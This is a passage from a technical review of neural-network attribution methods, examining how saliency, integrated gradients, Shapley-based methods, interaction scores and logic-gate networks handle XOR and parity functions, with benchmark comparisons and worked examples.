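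In the same test on longer formulas, saliency did worse with XOR, although it had done better with XOR on the random formulas when the measure was JSD. For each size from three to ten variables, the researchers compared a formula that alternates AND and OR with one that alternates XOR and AND. Averaged over the sizes, scores were lower with XOR, falling from 0.42 to 0.29 for saliency, from 0.54 to 0.24 for DeepLIFT, from 0.53 to 0.25 for Shapley values and from 0.67 to 0.50 for B-ReX. XOR again increases the number of inputs a method has to rank correctly, which lowers the scores of all methods.

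Both Shapley methods are meant to estimate the same values, but on AND one succeeded in 88% of rows and the other in 7%. A gap that large must come mostly from how they made the estimates, perhaps from the number of samples. KernelSHAP's poor results are therefore weak evidence about how Shapley values perform on XOR.

### Signs, baselines and equal shares

Jensen–Shannon divergence requires shares that are at least 0 and add up to 1, but many attribution scores are negative. The researchers used the default settings of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch. With these settings, Captum's saliency function returns absolute values, but its functions for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input return signed scores. The paper does not explain how the signed scores were converted into shares.

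The treatment of negative scores can decide the result on XOR. When the output is 0, IG on the multilinear extension with the midpoint as its baseline gives both inputs a score of −¼. Taking absolute values gives the inputs equal shares, which is correct. Replacing negative scores with 0 makes the total 0, so the shares are undefined. Saliency has a similar problem wherever the gradient is 0, as it ideally is for AND at (0,0).

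The numbers used for true and false are also unreported, and the published scores point to different answers. Gradient × input found both XOR inputs in 19.8% of rows. This would make sense if false was 0, because a false input would always score 0, and both XOR inputs are true in only a quarter of rows. But DeepLIFT would then also give every false input a score of 0 if it used Captum's default baseline of all zeros, so it could hardly have found both inputs in 82.6% of rows.

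The baseline may have been the benchmark's third truth value, "unassigned", which would be a more natural choice than all zeros. If "unassigned" was coded as a value halfway between false and true, using it as the baseline would have let IG and DeepLIFT avoid the cancellation that a corner baseline causes at (1,1). Without knowing the coding and the baseline, we can't tell how much of their good performance came from the choice of baseline.

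A comparison with an uninformed method, such as one that gives all twelve inputs equal scores, would also have helped. That method's JSD is 0.38 on three-input parity but only 0.06 on ten-input parity, because ten of the twelve inputs share the responsibility equally. This is lower than IG's average of 0.105 on the random ten-variable formulas with NOT and XOR. Equal scores would do worse on formulas where responsibility is less even, but a method's low JSD on a large formula may still be partly due to spreading relevance widely rather than assigning it accurately.

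Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that spreading relevance is why gradients beat the Shapley methods on formulas with XOR. One could check this by measuring how much of each method's score goes to inputs that the formula doesn't contain, and how much goes to inputs that it contains but that have no responsibility in that row. Any score on inputs outside the formula would show leakage between unrelated inputs. Score on inputs without responsibility could come from two gates sharing hidden units, which is one reading of the conjecture.

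### Irrelevant inputs as a reference

Another way to handle the problem of scale is to use irrelevant inputs to decide which scores are high. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built two-layer formulas for this purpose. In the simplest version, an AND, an OR and an XOR gate each receive two inputs, a final gate combines their results, and two further inputs have no effect. Each input is −1 or 1, so there are 256 rows. A larger version with three inputs per gate has 4,096 rows, and one whose inputs can take four values has 65,536.

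The networks were small convolutional networks and two-layer Transformers. The main results come from those with 100% accuracy on test rows held out from training. An attribution method fails on a row if it scores any input needed to determine the output below an irrelevant input. This test requires no assumption about what a score of 0 means, which is useful because many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores well above 0.

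The 2024 study tested 12 methods on nine datasets. Schwenke and Atzmueller expanded it in 2025 to 14 methods and 21 datasets, adding single gates with four inputs and pairs of identical gates. Including retrained copies, the second study used 404,880 networks. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy. The failure rates, averaged so that both outputs count equally, include:

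| Method | Rows with a needed input below an irrelevant one |
|---|---|
| IG | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| Deconvolution | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% |

IG had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods and was among the three best overall, but it missed needed information in about a quarter of cases. This is far better than chance, since with two irrelevant inputs, random scores would fail in two thirds of the rows that need one input and five sixths of those that need two.

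All the methods performed poorly on datasets with XOR gates. The studies did not include plain gradients, so they provide no direct evidence about saliency. Their XOR gates with more than two inputs differ from parity, so results for these larger gates reflect both XOR's reversals and the kind of redundancy found in AND and OR.

Schwenke and Atzmueller tested three ways of treating negative scores: leaving them unchanged, replacing them with 0, and taking their absolute values. For each attribution method, they kept the option that produced the fewest failures, which was absolute values for IG and replacement with 0 for DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. Because the best option differed between methods, the ranking in the comparison by Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues could have been affected by how they treated negative scores, which they did not report.

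They attribute the difficulty of XOR partly to giving each input only one score, which cannot represent an interaction between two inputs. This explains why one can't reconstruct XOR by adding up scores, but not why irrelevant inputs score higher than needed ones. Both inputs of a two-input XOR gate matter to the gate in every row of the truth table, and two equal scores are enough to show this.

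They also observe that a network can classify every row correctly while its numerical output still varies slightly with the irrelevant inputs. This observation fits the failures better, because gradient methods explain the numerical output and therefore give the irrelevant inputs scores too. As in the hand-built networks described earlier, these scores can be large even when the outputs hardly change.

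### When the pattern of scores reveals the answer

In a second experiment, the researchers in both studies masked, for each row, every input that the method scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. They then trained a new network on the masked rows. This network should be able to compute the formula if the needed inputs remain, but its accuracy should fall to what the remaining inputs allow if some were masked.

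The new networks were often more accurate than the remaining inputs should have allowed, because the choice of which inputs to mask gave them extra information. For example, suppose a method gives both XOR inputs a score of ¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0, and we mask every input with a negative score. Both inputs are then masked exactly when the output is 0, so a network can determine the output from the mask alone.

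In the 2024 study, guessing could explain most of the extra accuracy when a formula's final gate was AND or OR, but not when it was XOR. If some inputs to an AND are missing, for example, "false" is usually the better guess. On the largest dataset with a final XOR gate, every method leaked information about the output even through which irrelevant inputs were masked.

A common way to test explanations is to remove low-scoring inputs, retrain the network and check whether it still performs well. On XOR, a method could pass this test because its mistakes depend on the output.

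### XOR in image benchmarks

Two image benchmarks contain classes defined by XOR. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of a convolutional network by hand so they knew exactly how it worked. Small patterns in the image act as concepts, and one class requires exactly one of two concepts to be present in particular places.

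They argue that an explanation of this class should show both the concept that is present and the one that is absent, since adding the second would change the answer. Of 14 methods, only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME showed both, and only partly. Most gradient methods don't pass a signal back through a ReLU that is off. The detectors for the absent concept are off, so these methods give its location a score of 0.

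DeconvNet's success was partly accidental. The network computes XOR as "A or B, and not both". DeconvNet passes back only positive signals, so it highlights the absent concept B for its role in "A or B". But B matters in this image, which contains A, because adding B would make "not both" false, and DeconvNet's attribution leaves that condition out.

The network's ReLUs are capped at 1. With the published weights, its output for this class, given two concepts of strength A and B, is A + B when the sum is at most 1 and 2 − A − B when it is larger. This is the textbook XOR network, whose slopes in A and B can't both have the right sign when only one concept is present.

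IG scored highest overall for correctness, 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for saliency. LIME and KernelSHAP, which partly showed the absent concept, scored 0.41 and 0.44. These scores average over all five classes, so they don't show which method is best on XOR. Brandt and colleagues caution that IG's black baseline is better suited to classes that require a concept to be present than to classes that require one to be absent.

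The second benchmark, XAI-TRIS, uses trained networks. Its XOR images contain two small shapes of four squares each. Each shape is either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on the combination. The correct explanation consists of the pixels of both shapes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) compared methods including saliency, IG, DeepLIFT and LIME on 64 × 64 versions of these images. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, did significantly better than all the others on XOR.

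Two features of the comparison make that result harder to interpret. The researchers accepted networks with test accuracy above 90%, so some errors may come from the network rather than the attribution method. They also tuned each method's settings against correct explanations from a validation set. This helps methods with many settings more than it helps saliency, which has almost none.

### A correct slope for a noise input

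Gjølbye and colleagues also give a small XOR example in which the gradient is right about the network but still credits an input they consider irrelevant. Two independent signals, s1 and s2, determine the class by whether their signs agree. The network doesn't see the signals directly. Its inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where d is noise. The best classifier uses x3 to remove the noise:

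f = (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3)

The gradient of f, written in terms of the signals, is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). If both signals are 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 0), so the noise input x3 gets zero saliency. If s1 is 1 and s2 is −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so x3 gets twice the saliency of either input that carries a signal.

The slope of 2 is correct, since changing x3 alone would change the output by that much. Gjølbye and colleagues still count it as a false positive because x3 has no statistical relationship with the class. But x1 and x2 individually have no such relationship either, so testing inputs one at a time would discard all three.

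This kind of error cannot explain the results on complete truth tables. It arises because x3 shares noise with the other inputs, whereas the inputs of a complete truth table are independent of each other. An irrelevant input therefore can't help the network remove noise from a relevant one, so any slope the network has along that input at a corner is a by-product of how it fits the table.

### Tests without a correct answer

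*XAI-Units*, an attribution benchmark from 2025, lets users build a network for any formula of AND, OR and NOT, with true coded as 1 and false as −1. XOR can be written as (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2). The benchmark also includes trained networks to compare with its hand-built ones. A literature search found no attribution benchmark for Boolean or XOR networks from 2026.

Because it has no correct attributions for general formulas, its default measure for them is infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used as slopes to predict how the output will change when the inputs change, so lower is better.

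On XOR, an all-zero explanation can have lower infidelity than the ideal gradient. With bits encoded as 0 and 1, the ideal gradient at (1,0) is (1, −1). It correctly predicts the effect of flipping either bit alone. If both bits flip, it predicts a change of −2, but the output stays at 1, so the squared error is 4. If the three possible changes are equally likely, the average squared error is 4/3. Scores of (0, 0) have a squared error of 1 for each single flip and 0 for the double flip, so their average is 2/3. The lowest possible average is 4/9, from scores of (⅓, −⅓).

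When the test flips only one input at a time, the ideal gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the empty explanation has an infidelity of 1. An infidelity score for XOR is therefore meaningful only when reported with the set of input changes the test used.

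## Methods that recover what the gradient misses

Some tests of explanations flip one input at a time and check whether the attribution scores predict how the output changes. The same flips can produce the scores directly, without a gradient. Other methods score groups of inputs together, or build and train networks so that their gradients at Boolean inputs are more reliable.

### Flipping one input at a time

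To find the discrete derivatives in one row of the truth table, run the network on that row and on each of the n rows that differ from it in one bit:

Δᵢ = (1 − 2xᵢ) · [F(x with xᵢ flipped) − F(x)]

The factor 1 − 2xᵢ reverses the sign when flipping xᵢ changes it from 1 to 0. For XOR at (1,0), the outputs F(1,0) = 1, F(0,0) = 0 and F(1,1) = 0 give (1, −1). Every network that fits the table exactly gives the same result, including the ramp network, whose gradient is 0 at every corner, and the network with a slope of 100 for an irrelevant input. If a network matches the table only after thresholding, its outputs need thresholding before the subtraction, because small variations in the raw outputs would otherwise give irrelevant inputs small nonzero scores.

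With twelve inputs this takes 13 runs of the network, compared with one forward and one backward pass for the gradient.

Flipping one input at a time reveals nothing for AND at (0,0), because the output stays at 0 until both inputs change. Flipping pairs as well would solve this case, and for twelve inputs it takes only 79 runs in total. But in a ten-input AND whose inputs are all 0, the output changes only when all ten flip. Only a search of the complete truth table is certain to find every such combination, and that takes 4,096 runs for twelve inputs and about a trillion for forty.

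### How B-ReX searches for combinations

B-ReX, which had the lowest divergence in the benchmark by Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, shortens this search by testing blocks of inputs:

1. Divide the inputs into a few blocks.
2. Keep the values in some blocks, set all other inputs to "unassigned", and check whether the output is still the original one. Repeat this for different combinations of blocks.
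3. For each block P, look for a combination that doesn't give the original output but does once P is added. If k is the smallest number of other blocks left unassigned in such a case, every input in P gets a score of 1/(k+1). If there is no such case, they all get 0.
4. Divide each block that scored above 0 into smaller blocks and repeat.

The printed formula for k also counts P itself, which would give a decisive block a value of ½ instead of 1. The accompanying text counts only the other blocks, as above.

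An example is the XOR of x1 and x2 at (1,0) with ten irrelevant inputs, where the twelve inputs are divided into four blocks of three. If x1 and x2 are in different blocks, the output is known only when both of those blocks keep their values, so each scores 1 and the other two score 0. This eliminates six inputs at once. Dividing each remaining block into single inputs then isolates x1 and x2, provided the rest of the row keeps its values. The search needs at most 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 queries. Later partitions group inputs that have scored low so far and separate those that have scored high.

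The benchmark defines "unassigned" through strong Kleene logic, in which a gate has a definite output only if its known inputs determine it. False AND unassigned is false, but true AND unassigned is unassigned, and so is XOR with any unassigned input. For AND at (0,0), this correctly gives each input a score of ½, because either zero alone makes the output false, so x1 matters only once x2 is unassigned.

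Kleene logic can give the wrong result when a formula repeats a variable. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2) always equals x1. But at (1,1), leaving x2 unassigned makes both halves unassigned, so the whole formula is unassigned too. B-ReX would then give x2 a responsibility of 1, although x2 never affects the output.

The difficulty is greater for a network trained only on bits, because "unassigned" must be represented by a number. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't report such a number. The natural choice for bits of 0 and 1 is ½. With one XOR input at ½ and the other at 0 or 1, the multilinear extension, the textbook network and |x1 − x2| all output ½, the usual threshold. If an output of ½ counts as false, masking one input appears to change the answer at (1,0) but not at (1,1), even though flipping either input changes the answer in both rows.

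The exact fit that peaks at a sum of 1.5 does worse. At (1,0), setting x2 to ½ raises its output from 1 to 1.5, so the answer remains true and x2 gets a score of 0. A masking value of ½ makes the score depend on the network's arbitrary behaviour between corners, which querying the network was supposed to avoid.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues write that they trained the networks to test gradient-based methods. If B-ReX instead queried the formulas in Kleene logic, part of its lead on the benchmark came from avoiding the networks' interpolation errors.

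One could avoid using a third value for masked inputs by running the network on every combination of 0s and 1s for those inputs and treating the output as known only if all the results agree. This takes 2^m runs for m masked inputs. Alternatively, the network could learn the third value in training, but twelve three-valued inputs have 531,441 possible combinations.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

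Integrated gradients (IG) gives XOR the same scores, (0, 0), at (0,0) and (1,1) when the baseline is (0,0). Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, separates the two rows by applying IG twice. The IG score of x1 is itself a function of all the inputs, so IG can divide that score among them. For two different inputs the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x′ + αβ(x − x′) dα dβ

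where x′ is the baseline. The score Γᵢᵢ, the input's own effect, is what remains of its IG score after subtracting its cross terms. All the scores together add up to F(x) − F(x′).

For the multilinear extension of XOR with baseline (0,0), the IG score of x1 is x1 − x1·x2. At (1,1), applying IG again gives the whole of the first term to x1 and splits the second equally. The own effect of x1 is therefore 1 − ½ = ½, and the cross term is −½. The same holds for x2:

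| Input | Own effect of x1 | Own effect of x2 | Each of the two cross terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0 |

The row (1,1) now has two positive effects that cancel against a negative interaction, whereas at (0,0) the effects and the interaction are all 0. But like IG, the method depends on the baseline, so at (1,0) x2 still gets 0 for both its effect and its interaction, even though flipping it would change the output.

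For AND at (1,1), both own effects and both cross terms are each ¼, although neither input can raise the output from (0,0) by itself. So the own effect isn't quite what remains once interactions have been subtracted, which is how Janizek and colleagues interpret it.

### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

The formula uses second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are 0 everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. All of the interaction comes from the kinks, so after training, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the smooth function from the section on IG, here written ln(1 + e^(βz))/β.

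Smoothing makes the scores computable, but they can depend heavily on β. For the textbook XOR network at (1,1), the cross terms approach −0.35 as β grows. But for |x1 − x2|, the whole path from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the kink, and each cross term is −β/8, which is −1.25 at β = 10 and −12.5 at β = 100. The own effects grow by the same amount in the positive direction, so the total stays at 0 and a completeness check does not detect the dependence on β.

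Sharper smoothing also takes more computation. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of integration points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with β² and with the number of inputs.

Their XOR example shows why integrating along a path is useful. The plotted network is saturated at all four inputs, so its second derivatives there are 0, and a method that evaluates them only at the input detects no interaction. Integrated Hessians integrates them along a path that crosses the region where the output changes, so it detects the negative interaction at (1,1).

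For two binary inputs, the integral in Integrated Hessians can be replaced by the second discrete derivative, F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0), which takes four runs of the network and needs no smoothing. It equals −2 for any network that fits XOR exactly. Integrated Hessians is more useful when there are many inputs with continuous values. In the timing test by Janizek and colleagues, a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs would have taken about 1,000 hours.

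### What interaction scores leave out

The Shapley interaction index averages the second discrete derivative over the possible sets of other inputs, much as the Shapley value averages the effects of single inputs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) estimates this index and several alternatives by sampling. It rewrites each index as a weighted sum over all subsets of inputs, in which only the weights depend on the group being scored, so a single run of the network can update the scores of every group. The estimates are unbiased, but the number of runs needed for an exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

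For XOR from (0,0) to (1,1), each input's Shapley value is 0 and the pair's Shapley interaction index is −2, so the scores sum to −2, while the output changes by 0. n-Shapley values correct this by removing the interaction from the individual scores. Each input then scores 1 and the pair scores −2, which are the coefficients of the multilinear extension.

Sampling is unnecessary if a model is already a weighted sum of logical rules, as a decision tree is. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) provides closed formulas for the interaction scores of such a model. XOR consists of two such rules, "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1". Each contributes −1 to the pair's score, again giving −2.

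A pair's score is hard to interpret by itself. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative score may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. With a baseline of zeros, the pair scores −1 at (1,1) both for OR, where either input is enough, and for "x1 and not x2", where x2 turns off the effect of x1. The single scores distinguish the two gates, since they are (1, 1) for OR and (1, 0) for "x1 and not x2".

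More accurate single-input scores can't replace interaction scores for XOR. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of a function, the part that changes sign when every input switches between present and absent. XOR has no odd part, because switching both inputs never changes its output, so both its Shapley values are 0. The same is true of parity with any even number of inputs. Their estimator, OddSHAP, deliberately ignores the even part and had the best average rank of the eleven methods they compared, but it would still give (0, 0) on XOR.

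### Why parity needs interactions of every order

Pairwise interaction terms are enough to recover two-input XOR, but not parity of three or more inputs. With a baseline of zeros, the multilinear extension of parity gives each group of k inputs a coefficient of (−2)^(k−1). For three inputs, the coefficients are 1 for each input, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. At (1,1,1) they add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, which is the correct output, but without the triple they add up to −3.

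An exact explanation of n-input parity needs an interaction of order n. When the bits are random, any sum of terms that each omit at least one input is uncorrelated with parity, so the best such approximation is the constant ½.

Integrated Hessians doesn't score interactions beyond pairs, but its scores must still add up to the entire output. On three-input parity at (1,1,1), it gives each input an own effect of 4/9 and each cross term −1/18. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the inputs hardly interact.

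Methods for large inputs reduce computation by assuming that most interactions are absent. *SPEX* (2025) handles more than 1,000 features this way, but it can fail if the assumption is false. It suits parity well, because parity's Fourier expansion has only one nonzero coefficient besides the constant. A ten-input AND is much less sparse, since all 1,024 of its coefficients are nonzero.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX because it assumes that large interactions come with smaller ones among the same features. This is often true of language models. XOR violates the assumption completely, since its Fourier expansion contains the product u1·u2 but neither u1 nor u2 alone. ProxySPEX looks for interactions by fitting decision trees that split on one input at a time, and no first split of the XOR table reduces a tree's error.

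### Logical formulas as explanations

A list of interaction scores soon becomes too long to read. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, summarise it by giving scores to logical formulas. They first divide the prediction into one term for each subset of inputs. One of their two ways of doing this uses Harsanyi dividends, which for XOR at (1,1), with masked inputs set to 0, are the same 1, 1 and −2. The relevance of a formula is the sum of the terms for the subsets on which it is true:

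| Formula | Relevance for XOR at (1,1) |
|---|---|
| x1 and not x2 | 1 |
| x2 and not x1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | −2 |
| x1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The first three lines show that the output is 0 because each input alone would have raised it, but together they cancel. For a language model's judgement of "That was not bad", the method similarly assigns high relevance to the combination of "not" and "bad", and little to either word without the other.

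Schnake and colleagues also search for the formula that best summarises a prediction, which is the one whose true and false values across the subsets correlate best with the terms. This search may not return XOR even when the function is XOR. If it allows every formula and weights all four subsets equally, "not both" has a correlation of 0.94, while "exactly one", which is XOR, has 0.82. The two formulas differ only on the empty subset, so they tie if the search leaves that subset out.

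The number of terms doubles with each added input. In practice, Schnake and colleagues compute terms only for subsets of up to four features, so they would omit the highest-order term of a five-input parity.

### Training with noise

One can also try to control gradients during training instead of working around unreliable ones. Adding noise to the inputs improved the decision boundary in the XOR experiment described earlier, and in an ideal case it also determines the gradients.

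Suppose each training example is a random corner plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and keeps the corner's label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output that minimises the usual losses is the probability that the label is 1 given the noisy input. A noisy value x came from a bit of 1 with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − ½)/σ²))

The ideal network for XOR is p(x1) + p(x2) − 2·p(x1)·p(x2), the multilinear extension of XOR with a smooth ramp p applied to each input. Its slopes have the correct signs at all four corners, both inputs have slopes of equal size, and irrelevant inputs have a slope of exactly 0.

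| Noise σ | Output at (1,0) | Slopes at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | (0.32, −0.32) |
| 0.2 | 0.99999 | (0.00009, −0.00009) |

With little noise, the slopes are so small that ordinary training errors could easily be larger than the slopes themselves. The logit has much larger slopes, about 12.5 and −12.5 at σ = 0.2, but they depend on rare examples, since only about seven in a million noisy inputs at that point have the opposite label. With more noise, the slopes are easier to learn, but the network no longer fits the table exactly. A finite training run does not guarantee the sign or size of the slopes.

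### Matching the slopes directly

A more direct approach is to include the desired slopes in the loss. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, train networks to match both the values and the derivatives of a target function. For a Boolean function, the discrete derivatives can serve as the targets:

loss = Σ over rows [ (F(x) − f(x))² + Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ − Δᵢf(x))² ]

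If this loss reaches 0, the gradient is correct at every corner. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that for any choice of values and gradients at a finite number of points, there is a ReLU network that matches them, so some network always achieves a loss of 0.

Cocola and Hand (2020) prove in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that training finds the solution for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and biases. The inputs must be distinct and have length 1, and rows of −1 and 1 bits meet both conditions after division by √n. The width their proof requires grows with about the 14th power of the number of rows, which means more than 10^50 hidden units for 4,096 rows. They expect that a more careful proof would need fewer.

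*Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives* (2022) describes ReLU networks as converging relatively poorly under this kind of training. One likely reason is that moving a kink slightly doesn't change the slope at a corner unless the kink crosses that corner, so the slope part of the loss doesn't indicate which way to move the kinks.

Even a loss of 0 does not constrain the function between the corners. Adding c·x1·x3²·(1 − x3)² to an exact fit changes neither its values nor its slopes at any corner, but IG with a baseline of zeros then gives the irrelevant input x3 a score of −c/30 when x1 and x3 are both 1.

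The approach is also circular as an explanation of a Boolean function, because calculating the target slopes requires the truth table, and saliency then returns the slopes used in training. It makes more sense if the gradients have another use, such as guiding a search. The more common practice of penalising large gradients would be harmful here, because a network can reduce that penalty to 0 at the corners by becoming flat there, like the ramp network.

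### Networks made of logic gates

A network's architecture can also give it the right slopes. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) replace ordinary hidden units with two-input gates. During training, each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, each in its multilinear form. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this last step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

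A single gate that has converged to XOR has the correct gradient at every corner. A gate that is still 90% XOR and 10% OR computes x1 + x2 − 1.9·x1·x2, so its slopes at (1,0) are 1 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −1. The gradient is also correct at every corner for any circuit of converged gates that uses each input only once, because composing multilinear gates without reusing inputs gives the multilinear extension of the whole formula.

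The guarantee fails when an input reaches the same gate by two routes. If both inputs of an XOR gate carry x3, the gate computes 2·x3 − 2·x3². This is 0 when x3 is 0 or 1, but its slope is 2 at x3 = 0 and −2 at x3 = 1. An irrelevant input can therefore have a steeper slope than a decisive one, even in a network whose gates are all correct. Petersen and colleagues wire their gates at random, so an input can easily reach a later gate by two routes.

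With other soft gates, the gradient is not guaranteed to be correct even for a single gate. Wright's gate for negated XOR is the multilinear extension, so its slopes match the discrete derivatives. Wright's AND gate outputs ¼ at (1,0) and has slopes of ¼ and ¾ there, but the discrete derivatives are 0 and 1, so the gradient in these networks is more faithful for XOR than for AND.

*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) builds networks from Fourier coefficients instead of gates. Each coefficient measures a function's correlation with the parity of one subset of inputs. XOR is itself a parity, so it needs only one coefficient besides the constant, and one can read the interaction directly from the weights. A sum of these parity terms is multilinear, so its slopes at the corners are correct, but a general function of n inputs may need all 2ⁿ terms.

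Once a network consists of gates, an explanation can follow the gates and ignore gradients. Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025), in *eXpLogic*, trace the active paths backwards from an output to the inputs. They reverse a sign whenever a path passes through a negation, so the result shows whether the presence or the absence of each input supported the decision. They tested this on five gate networks with an average accuracy of 91.2% on black-and-white MNIST digits, by changing each image in the direction its explanation indicated until the predicted class switched:

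| Method | Average distance to a switch | Images that switched |
|---|---|---|
| eXpLogic | 5.9 | 91.2% |
| Random direction | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| Plain gradient | 12.8 | 69.5% |
| IG | 12.8 | 18.6% |

Both gradient methods did worse than a random direction. eXpLogic needed smaller changes but didn't switch more images than chance. The test has no separate results for XOR gates, which are the hardest case for eXpLogic because its sign rule depends only on the type of gate and on which input the path came through. That works for "x1 and not x2", but for XOR any fixed sign is wrong in half of the truth table's rows.

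Gate networks are also hard to train. If all 16 functions have equal weight, a gate outputs ½ for every input and its slope is 0, so no training signal passes through it. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) identifies the weakening of gradients through stacked soft gates as a central problem, and trains the gate network to imitate an ordinary neural network. Inspecting the copy's gates can then explain the function the original has learned. It doesn't explain the original's gradients, because the two networks can agree on every Boolean input and still have different slopes.
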